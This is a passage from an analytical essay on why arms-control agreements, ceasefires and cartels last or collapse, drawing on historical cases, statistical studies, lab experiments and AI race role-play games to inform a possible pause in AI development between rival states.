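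The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. None of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since, but France and China, which did not sign, did so until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The Americans and Soviets moved their testing underground, where they carried out well over a thousand more tests. The treaty therefore did little to slow the design of new weapons, but it ended most radioactive fallout, a major reason the public had turned against testing.

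The narrower deal lasted so much longer partly because it restricted less. A government that wanted to try a new warhead could legally test it in a tunnel, so it gained little by breaking the treaty. The parties also planned for a breach. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept an active underground programme, well-staffed laboratories, better detection and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly. These measures shortened any lead the Soviet Union could gain from a second surprise. The timing also helped, because both countries had just finished enormous test series and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders.

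The written text probably mattered less than any of these. A later halt to all explosive testing has lasted for decades with no treaty in force. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which these governments signed in 1996, never took effect because some states whose ratification it required, including the United States and China, did not ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to *Правила Судного дня*, a history of arms control in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

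The restraint has since come under strain. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026) reports that Trump ordered preparations for nuclear tests in October 2025 and accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied. In July 2026, *Как продлить жизнь оружию, которое нельзя испытать заново*, an article about ageing American missiles on the Russian military website Topwar, still gave 1992 as the year of the last full American test.

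The current unwritten moratorium on nuclear testing has outlasted the one that began in 1958 partly because the nuclear powers can now check old warheads without nuclear explosions. They use computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States also has data from more than a thousand explosions, so a general return to testing would probably help its rivals more. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union was behind, had the most to gain from resuming, and had new designs ready to test.

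### SALT I: counting launchers and leaving warheads free

The Interim Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The agreement set no limit on bombers or on the number of warheads a missile could carry.

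American engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles in its silos with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. It also fitted 31 submarines with 496 Poseidon missiles carrying about ten warheads each. The United States could now strike more than 6,000 targets from these 1,046 launchers, without having added any. The Soviet Union first tested such missiles in 1973 and soon deployed larger ones.

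| Strategic warheads (rounded American estimates) | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1977 | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Over 10,000 | About 10,000 |

The figures vary with how analysts count the weapons on bombers, but every count rises steeply.

The freeze did not cause this growth. The United States first flew a missile with separately aimed warheads in August 1968, more than a year before the talks began, and would almost certainly have deployed it anyway. The two governments discussed a ban. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow would not accept. The Soviet proposal banned production but allowed testing, so that the Soviets could catch up. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and the Americans were reluctant to give up a lead. Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations for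 Nixon, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would be like.

The launcher freeze held. The Soviet Union had been adding a couple of hundred silos a year in the late 1960s, but it stopped. When the agreement expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it. They signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979. As Kommersant notes, the US Senate did not ratify it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, but the two sides kept to its limits in practice. They did so until the United States deliberately exceeded one of them in November 1986.

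SALT I is therefore an example of rivals keeping an agreement that required them to give up little. It may even have increased the danger of war. A missile with ten warheads is a more tempting target than a single-warhead missile, because an attacker who uses two warheads on its silo can destroy ten.

### New START: limits that outlived their inspections

New START, signed by Presidents Obama and Medvedev in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. To verify the warhead counts, inspectors could visit missile bases up to eighteen times a year, choose a missile, and count the warheads on it.

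The treaty left several ways around these limits. It did not count stored warheads, which either country could load onto missiles fairly quickly, as TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary, points out. It also counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, as Eric Edelman, a former US defence official, noted in a 2021 essay for CSBA, a Washington think tank. Nor did it limit missile defences or tactical nuclear weapons, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) from Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. Tactical weapons are shorter-range arms meant mainly for the battlefield, and Russia has many more of them than the United States.

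The United States and Russia met New START's limits by February 2018, when Russia declared 1,444 warheads. But Russia complained that the United States had wrongly excluded some converted launchers and bombers from its count. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years.

New START's inspections stopped first. In August 2022 Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, saying, according to TASS, that Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine made it impossible for Russian inspectors to travel to the United States. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and ended the required data exchanges. Even then, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), both governments said they still observed the numerical limits. So for three years each relied on satellites, intelligence and the other's word.

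In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea in October, but The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) quotes him as later saying "If it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### After New START

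It is unclear whether anything replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) also describes a February agreement to keep the limits for at least six months. But when those six months ended in August, a source in the Russian foreign ministry told the newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published the same day, says that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions.

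Russia's declared policy is to stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is complying. Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* (2026) summarises an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. The total exceeds the old limit of 1,550 partly because the estimate counts bombers' weapons individually. The warheads on missiles alone come to 1,596, which would be 3 percent over the limit, but an outside estimate is too rough to establish such a small breach. Data exchanges and inspections could have settled the question.

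In the United States, the argument is about whether to load more warheads. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the Trump administration would be right to do so. The Pentagon is also studying a strategy with more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered, according to an NBC report cited in *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (Soha, 2026). *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told the Senate that his department was increasing the president's nuclear options.

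Diplomacy has produced little so far. In October, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

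The war in Ukraine most directly explains the end of inspections, but the treaty expired for a different reason. New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, so it would have ended when it did even if relations had been warm. The attempt to replace it or informally prolong it failed, and American officials gave China as a main reason. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026. China had about 600 warheads in 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Beijing refuses to join until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Russia answers that any wider treaty should include Britain and France.

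The INF Treaty had already met the same difficulty. Edelman recounts that Russian officials complained from 2005 that it barred Russia and the United States from missiles that China, Pakistan and Iran were free to build. In 2007 the two countries tried to interest other governments in a worldwide version, but none agreed. Edelman dates Russia's decision to develop forbidden missiles to around 2008. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after years of failed attempts to bring Russia back into compliance. So a limit between two rivals can weaken because a third country is catching up, even if the original quarrel has not changed.

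Edelman also thinks hostility itself matters. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and Russia quickly agreed in 2002 to cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Progress became much harder as relations worsened. This fits Gray's claim that arms control works best when it is needed least. However, both sides said they kept to the New START limits for three years during the war in Ukraine, which fits the claim less well, although neither may have wanted to pay for more warheads at the time.

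### Gunboats on the Great Lakes

During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the lakes between Canada and the northern states. By the end of the war, the British had a 112-gun ship on Lake Ontario, with more guns than Nelson's flagship had carried at Trafalgar. In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting US secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, exchanged notes that ended the race. Each country could keep one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. Each vessel was limited to 100 tons and one 18-pound cannon. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice.

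Britain and the United States still disputed fishing rights, the Oregon country and much of the border, and many Americans still hoped to annex Canada. The competition moved ashore, where Britain strengthened the forts at Kingston and Quebec and dug the Rideau Canal, which let it supply Lake Ontario without passing American guns on the St Lawrence. The Americans began a fort on Lake Champlain and found in 1818 that it was on the British side of the border.

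Both sides exceeded the limits at times. Britain armed extra vessels after the 1837 rebellions in Canada and raids from the American side. In 1843 the United States launched an iron warship on Lake Erie several times larger than the notes allowed, and Britain protested but did not retaliate in kind. The agreement came closest to ending in November 1864, after Confederate agents had used Canada as a base for raids. The United States gave notice that it would leave, then withdrew the notice the following March, when the Civil War was nearly over. The two governments have since adapted the rules to allow training and patrol ships.

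By then they had settled many other disputes. They agreed on the border as far as the Rocky Mountains in 1818, on the frontier of Maine in 1842 and on Oregon in 1846, and in 1871 they sent their claims from the Civil War to arbitration. These settlements help explain why nobody fortified the border in 1900, but not how the agreement survived the crisis of 1837, when the quarrels over Maine and Oregon were still unresolved.

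Geography better explains the early decades. Each side could see the other's shipyards, so if one began to build, the other could start within weeks, and the first would gain a season's advantage at most. Britain could also threaten the American coast with its ocean fleet, and the Americans could threaten Canada by land, so neither needed a fleet on the lakes to deter the other. Both legislatures were glad to save the money.

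### Article IV: how to leave a claim undecided

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In February 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party coming ashore. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised nobody's claim but reserved the right to make their own. Governments traditionally support a claim to territory by showing that they have occupied and administered it, so each country had reason to build huts, issue stamps and appoint magistrates.

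The twelve countries working in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 informally agreed that their research would not affect anyone's claim. The Antarctic Treaty, which they signed in December 1959, turned this understanding into law. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and gives the main parties the right to inspect each other's stations at any time. Article IV deals with the claims in a few sentences:

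- By joining, no country gives up a claim or a basis for making one.
- By joining, no country accepts or rejects anyone else's claim.
- Nothing that a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim.
- No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force.

Argentina and Britain could therefore both sign without conceding anything to each other. The rule about later activities does the most to prevent a race. If Argentina builds another station in the sector they both claim, it doesn't affect either country's legal claim, so Britain has less need to build one in response.

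Suppose the fleets in the fishing example still disagreed about who owned the bank, but agreed that fishing during the closed season could never count as evidence of ownership. Suppose also that a future court would honour this agreement. Cheating would then yield only fish, so its value would fall from 9 to 5, and the closed season could survive a 37.5 percent yearly risk of collapse from their quarrel, instead of 6.25 percent.

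The Twelve Years' Truce did not give overseas claims comparable protection, so every fort the Dutch acquired in the Indies strengthened their position when the truce expired.

Governments do not fully trust Article IV. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay so that her child would be born there, and Chile arranged an Antarctic birth some years later. Under the treaty, these births added nothing to either country's claim, but both governments apparently thought a civilian population might help their claims if the treaty ever collapsed. Countries also still choose sites for research stations partly to gain influence. But these moves cost little compared with a naval race, and nobody has fought over Antarctic territory under the treaty. Even when Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands to the north in 1982, their officials kept meeting on Antarctic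 business.

### Testing the explanations

Compliance was easy to verify under both agreements that survived, but it was also easy to verify under the naval treaties and the 1972 launcher freeze. Good verification may be necessary, at least for keeping secret violations small, but it did not stop Japan from openly leaving the naval treaties or the superpowers from multiplying their warheads.

The low value of what was at stake explains the Antarctic case better than the Great Lakes case. In 1959 nobody knew of anything in Antarctica that was worth the cost of extracting, whereas control of the lakes had decided campaigns only a few years before the 1817 agreement. The Antarctic treaty was tested later, when interest in the continent's oil and minerals grew after the energy crises of the 1970s. The parties finished negotiating rules for mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify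 them, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. The treaty survived, but this was only a partial test because no company had found a deposit that it was ready to exploit.

Later settlement of the underlying dispute does not explain in general why some arms limits lasted, since the Antarctic claims are as unsettled as they were in 1959. It does help explain why the limits on the Great Lakes held after 1871. A more likely general explanation is how much a side could improve its position in the wider dispute by being the first to resume the restricted activity.

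| Agreement | Gain from resuming first | Competition that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Large for a power that expected to fall behind | Cruisers, carriers, then larger battleships | Japan withdrew |
| Test stop, 1958 | Months of lead in testing | Missile building and secret preparation | Soviet resumption |
| Test ban, 1963 | Small | Underground tests | Still in force |
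| SALT I, 1972 | Small, since silos took years to build | Warheads per missile | Expired; both kept the limits |
| New START, 2010 | Moderate, from loading stored warheads | Tactical and other uncounted weapons | Expired without a successor |
| Great Lakes, 1817 | One building season | Forts and a canal | Still in force |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Almost none for a territorial claim | Research stations | Still in force |

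The pattern fits the theory, but anyone rating these gains already knows how the agreements ended, a common problem that can bias the ratings. SALT I and New START are also harder for the theory to explain, because neither side rushed to break out of either agreement and both expired on dates fixed in advance.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty can neutralise an advantage only if it is a legal right. A territorial claim has force only to the extent that other governments recognise it, so they can agree that nothing done while the treaty is in force will strengthen or weaken it. The same approach would fail for a battleship, which works whether or not other governments recognise it. If one AI developer trained a more capable model during a pause, no clause could make its rivals' models equal to it, and the developer would keep the knowledge it had gained even if it deleted the model.

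But some parts of the rivalry over AI do concern rights. Governments might one day divide a limited amount of permitted training among countries or companies, as the German coal cartel divided output among its members. If they seemed likely to base the shares on how many chips each party owned, each would have an incentive to buy chips during the pause. Governments could remove that incentive by agreeing at the start to base later shares on holdings at a date before the pause began. Each party could then wait to bargain over shares without weakening its claim, though its rivals might still want extra chips to use once the pause ended.

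## Statistical studies and laboratory experiments

Some researchers have looked beyond a few memorable cases by compiling lists of ceasefires, arms treaties and cartels and comparing those that lasted with those that did not. Others have run laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers arm, bargain and fight over small sums of money. The lists cover real governments and firms, but those governments and firms chose when to sign and on what terms. In the experiments, the researcher decides which players can make a deal, but the players are usually students.

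Researchers often compare lifespans by estimating a hazard, the chance that an agreement still in force will fail in the next year. If the hazard is 10 percent every year, about 35 percent of agreements survive for ten years. If peacekeepers cut it to 5 percent, about 60 percent survive that long. The method can also include agreements that have not ended. A ceasefire that was six years old when the researcher stopped collecting data is counted as lasting at least six years, because recording its lifespan as exactly six years would treat it as having failed then, and leaving it out would ignore the years it held.

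### Ceasefires: the terms or the balance

Like a partial arms-control agreement, a ceasefire often leaves the underlying dispute unsettled. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) compared 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 onward to find out why some fall apart within days or months while others hold for years. Rivals may sign strong terms because they are already likely to stay at peace, so a lasting ceasefire doesn't by itself show that its terms made a difference. Fortna therefore controlled for other conditions that affect the chance of peace, including how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was.

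With those conditions held constant, ceasefires with stronger terms lasted longer. *Scraps of Paper?* singles out demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions for resolving disputes. None of these measures decides who owns the disputed territory. A demilitarised zone slows a surprise attack, which gives the defender more time to respond. Peacekeepers can report who fired first, and a joint commission can deal with a stray patrol before either army responds.

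Fortna also found that states usually put more effort into the terms when peace will be hard to keep. This makes her result more convincing, because if the strongest agreements follow the worst wars, a simple comparison of how long agreements last will understate how useful strong terms are.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring, penalties and rewards can help former enemies cooperate, but doubt that these measures are enough once one side believes another war would bring it better terms. They found that ceasefires brought about by outside pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle outcomes, probably because both sides then had a clear idea of what more fighting would bring.

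Suppose two armies stop fighting because a great power threatens to cut off their supplies, when one of them was a week from victory. Peacekeepers then move in between them. Fortna's results suggest that peace will last longer with the peacekeepers than without them. Werner and Yuen's results suggest that it will still be more fragile than a peace the armies had reached by themselves. These findings are compatible, but there is disagreement over which matters more. Werner and Yuen think that getting the terms right may matter more than any means of enforcing them.

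The data make it hard to decide between them. Outside powers that press for a ceasefire often help to supply the peacekeepers, so the harmful pressure and the helpful enforcement often occur in the same cases. The 48 ceasefires also involve fewer than 48 separate rivalries, because Israel and its neighbours fought several wars in the period, as did India and Pakistan.

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover ceasefires between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when a foreign power had replaced the loser's government. An essay on E-International Relations cites the study as showing that regime change sustains peace more reliably than peacekeeping troops do. The study covers wars between states, so a country can count as peaceful during an insurgency.

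The longer record gives Werner and Yuen some support. A victor who installs a new government changes what the loser wants, which removes the dispute instead of just enforcing a settlement. But victors can usually do this only after a crushing defeat, and the defeat alone might keep the peace for a while. Rivals negotiating a moratorium also lack this option, since neither can replace the other's government. The nearest commercial equivalent is a merger, like the one that ended the race among Norway's cement producers.

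### Two theses on arms treaties

There is much less statistical work on how long arms agreements last. Two of the few attempts are unpublished student theses with small samples.

Nelson (2013), in her Berkeley doctoral dissertation *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, compiled 43 negotiations between 1945 and 2010 in which the United States took part, 35 of which produced an agreement. She argues that negotiators who aim low, by limiting an agreement's scope and duration, get agreements quickly but that these do not last. She presents both claims as findings in her abstract, but her data only weakly support the claim that such agreements do not last and do not support the claim that they are reached quickly.

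Modest aims did not make negotiations noticeably faster. Most talks of every kind ended within four years, whether or not they succeeded, and those that also sought transparency measures, such as inspections and data exchanges, took no longer than the others. Nelson concedes in her conclusion that saying modest goals make agreement more likely would overstate the evidence.

To study durability, Nelson gave each agreement a score from 0 to 7, with one point for broad scope and the rest for terms such as verification, data exchange, review conferences and warning systems. States were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored above 3. But only three agreements scored 6 or 7, so one more withdrawal would have raised that group's rate by 33 percentage points. Student assistants rated the agreements, and Nelson acknowledges that a second round of ratings would have been a useful check.

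The agreements' lifespans are even less informative, because 24 of the 35 were still in force when she wrote. Six had taken effect and then ended, but only the ABM Treaty ended because a party withdrew. The others expired on schedule, were replaced by a successor or had served their purpose. Violations rarely ended an agreement either. Twelve of the 35 had been violated at least once, though some violations were as minor as a late notice of troop movements.

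Later events count against Nelson's result. She attributed the durability of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, to intrusive inspections and information exchanges. Russia had suspended its participation in 2007, and it withdrew completely in 2023. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. The INF Treaty and New START have also ended. All four treaties were in force in 2013 and relied heavily on inspection or observation, but this did not preserve them once relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed.

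One of Nelson's comparisons is relevant to a pause in development. Eight of eleven negotiations over limits on nuclear weapons succeeded, but only four of seven over nuclear testing did. She suggests that states are more willing to reduce their arsenals than to give up developing new weapons. But one more success would have raised the rate for testing to 71 percent, almost the same as the 73 percent for limits.

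Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis at the University of Denver, examined 29 agreements that had taken effect. Budlong called an agreement long if it had lasted more than 24 years. She recorded whether each one had a body for settling disputes, a verification regime, a nuclear-armed member and a way of transferring technology, and then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of features that accompany an outcome. Her formula for a long life is

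dispute body + no verification + nuclear-armed member

In this method a plus sign means "or", so the formula covers every agreement except those with verification but no dispute body and no nuclear-armed member. Of the 29 agreements, 23 had a nuclear-armed member and 17 had no verification, so the formula covers most of them and gives negotiators little guidance.

The 24-year threshold causes further problems. An agreement that took effect in 2000 still counted as short when Budlong wrote, however well it was working. The ABM Treaty lasted long enough to count as a success, although the United States had abandoned it. Budlong also treated an expired treaty as still in force if it had a successor. She acknowledges many of these limits and warns that, because the sample is so small, one error in the data could change the findings.

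Budlong found that agreements without verification tended to last. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinate voluntary controls on nuclear exports, had survived 47 and 46 years without it. Most of the agreements with verification were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, which had far more reason to suspect each other. Budlong thinks very strict verification might cause quarrels. But the same pattern would appear if verification helped and governments used it only where they expected trouble.

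### How easy cases make agreements look durable

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) examined this kind of distortion in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They argued that many of the treaties states obeyed had required little change in their behavior. They were responding to scholars who had seen that states obey most of their treaties most of the time and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a deeper agreement each party usually gains more by cheating, so deterring cheating takes a stronger threat of punishment.

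Suppose 100 pairs of rival governments could each refrain from some activity for ten years. In 60 pairs, neither side much wants to do it, and 90 percent of these pairs refrain with or without an agreement. In the other 40 pairs, both sides are tempted, and only 20 percent refrain without an agreement, but 40 percent do with one. Governments sign more readily when they are giving up little, so 50 pairs in the first group sign an agreement and only 10 in the second do.

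| Pairs that refrained for ten years | With an agreement | Without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard pairs | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All pairs | 49 of 60 (82%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |

The agreements changed the outcome for only two of the 60 pairs that signed. Four of the ten hard pairs among them refrained, and only two would have done so without an agreement, so an agreement doubled the chance of restraint among the hard pairs. A researcher who sees only the totals will find a much larger overall difference, with pairs that signed refraining 44 percentage points more often than pairs that did not.

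The bias can also make a useful measure look harmful. Suppose only the hard pairs use inspectors, and the inspectors account for the whole improvement from 20 to 40 percent. Agreements with inspectors then succeed 40 percent of the time, and agreements without them 90 percent. Something like this may have happened in Budlong's sample.

Political scientists have argued about the size of the distortion in one well-documented case. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty, under Article VIII of its charter, not to restrict payments for current trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that the countries that accepted this duty generally honoured it. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to allow for whatever had made those countries willing to accept it, and found that the commitment had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year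 by comparing countries that had been similar beforehand, and still found an effect. These researchers had decades of records on many countries, far more data than anyone studying arms treaties has.

### Cartels

Firms that secretly fix prices have much the same problem as rival states, because they cannot ask a court to enforce their bargain. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the research on these cartels. They lasted about five years on average, but few were close to that average. Many broke up within a year or so, and others lasted more than a decade.

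Cheating ended some of these cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that new competitors and changing economic conditions were bigger threats. When demand or costs shifted, members had to renegotiate how much each would sell, and some price wars that looked like punishment for cheating were part of this bargaining. A new competitor can disrupt arms limits just as much, as American complaints about China showed when New START expired.

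In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow applied hazard analysis to 81 recent international cartels that competition authorities had caught. The cartels had lasted about eight years on average. They distinguished cartels that the authorities ended from those that ended through cheating, internal disputes or the entry of new firms.

Cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when sales departed from the agreed shares. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, a producer that had sold more than its quota was supposed to buy from one that had sold less. Such payments resemble the shares of sealskins that helped end hunting at sea. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have made the quarrels worse, but cartels already in trouble would also have had more cheating to punish.

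The study partly supports the theory that patience helps cooperation. How long cartels lasted depended on changes in the firms' own finances, which affect how badly they need money now, but not on market interest rates.

These lifespans are a poor guide to how long a pause would last. The sample leaves out cartels that stayed hidden, which may have lasted longer, and those that collapsed before anyone noticed them. Prosecutors also ended most of the cartels in the sample, so nobody knows how long they would have survived otherwise. What the members quarrelled about is more useful evidence, because rivals of any kind may have to renegotiate who gets what when conditions change.

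### Experiments on arming, fighting and settling

Experimenters can avoid the selection effect by randomly choosing which players may make a deal. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) had pairs of volunteers spend money to compete for a prize. Before the contest, one player could offer the other a payment to give up the prize.

In the fleets' contest, each fleet expected to gain 25 by fighting over a bank worth 100. If the northern fleet can make one binding offer, the southern fleet should accept anything above 25, which would leave the northern fleet with almost 75. Binding offers reduced conflict in the experiment, but players offered more equal shares than this reasoning predicts, and recipients still rejected about 30 percent of the offers.

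In another version, a player could take the payment and fight anyway. Some players still paid, although self-interested players should offer nothing and every pair should then fight. Pairs did better than they would have without side payments, but not as well as when offers were binding. Unenforceable promises therefore helped, at least between people with no history of betrayal.

*When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) reports a related experiment in which players could toss a coin for the prize if both agreed. A coin toss for the fishing bank is worth 50 to each fleet. If the northern fleet's boats are twice as effective as its rival's, it expects to gain 44 by fighting, so it should accept the toss. If they are three times as effective, it expects to gain 56 and should refuse. As predicted, the option of a coin toss prevented some fights between players of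 similar strength. It also prevented some between very unequal players, although in theory the stronger one should always fight.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports an experiment in which players could divide a sum of money peacefully or fight over it. The winner of a fight had an advantage in later rounds. Players chose to fight more often when the game was more likely to continue.

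A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that the two fleets split 100 a year from the bank equally and each spends 10 a year on guard boats, so each keeps 40. If they fight, the battle destroys 40 of that year's catch, but the winner then has the bank to itself and no longer needs guard boats. A fleet with an even chance of winning expects 20 in the year of the battle (half of the remaining 60, minus 10 for guard boats) and 50 in each later year (half of 100). Compared with sharing, it loses 20 in the year of the battle and gains 10 in each later year, so it does better by fighting if the bank will be worth fishing for more than two further years.

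A long future helps cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma because the victim of cheating can still retaliate. But if the side that resumed first could permanently prevent the other from competing, a long and valuable future would make breaking a moratorium more tempting.

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) studied players who earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike the other, who then lost almost all ability to earn and could not strike back. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, and a balance of power also helped keep the peace. When trade benefited both players, they were less likely to attack each other but did not necessarily arm less.

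The effect of secrecy is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why rivals keep inspectors out, but it is more informative about deterrence than about arms control, where each side must also check that the other is keeping its promises.

### Role-play exercises on AI races

The best-known role-play exercise on AI competition is *Intelligence Rising*. Teams play governments and AI companies and decide over several turns what to develop and whom to cooperate with, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years.

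Players often negotiated international agreements, but these frequently came under strain. Racing made the games less stable, and the facilitators came to see cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, as it plausibly would in a real pause, since a country that can steal a rival's model can benefit from the rival's work without visibly training anything. Sudden crises sometimes changed the direction of a game.

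These game results don't show how often a real agreement would hold. The designers decided how dangerous advanced AI would be and what would happen to a team that neglected safety, so their choices partly determined the value of cooperation. The patterns also depend on the facilitators' judgement. A stronger test would run the same game many times and randomly vary one rule, such as whether teams could inspect each other or how long they had to respond to a breakout.

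*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project about a race between the United States and China, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. A single exercise can reveal a move that planners had overlooked, but such exercises are much less useful for estimating how likely that move is.

Some researchers have tried to repeat wargames more often by replacing the human players with language models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national-security experts with simulated teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly, so even thousands of simulated games may not show what officials would do.

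### Students, officials and governments

In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience to play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to reject a low offer, and those with more experience made higher demands. Real negotiators might therefore reject lopsided side payments even more often than Kimbrough and Sheremeta's volunteers did.

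Students may be adequate substitutes for leaders in other respects. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared many experiments run on both leaders and ordinary people, and found that the two groups usually responded to a change in conditions in much the same way. An experiment with students can therefore help show whether binding offers reduce conflict, even if the share of students who reject an offer is not a reliable estimate of the share of governments that would.

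Most of these experiments also used individuals, whereas states and firms are groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons and found that groups usually competed harder against each other than individuals did. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how readily governments and companies would cooperate. The volunteers also usually play for only an hour or two, and the person who makes a deal is the one who has to keep it. In Japan, by contrast, moderate officials joined the naval treaties, and the opponents who displaced them withdrew.

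## Models of an AI pause between rival states

No two governments have yet agreed to stop training larger AI systems, so nobody can measure how long such agreements last. A few researchers have modelled a pause instead. Their models cannot predict how long a real pause would hold, but they show what that would depend on and help test particular proposals.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

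Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, the leader's AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers. If developed at full speed, it would surpass human scientists in every field 18 months later.

The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag.

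In a simplified version, suppose the gap is 100 units. The follower's own research closes 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of whatever gap remains. The follower starts at 16.7 units a month, a speed that would close the gap in six months. By the time the gap is down to 50, diffusion adds only 6.6 units a month, and the total speed is 10. The catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

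where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is diffusion's initial contribution divided by that of the follower's own research. Here u is 3.9 and T is 12 months. In Gan's full model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. He did not measure this share. He inferred it from a lag and a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed.

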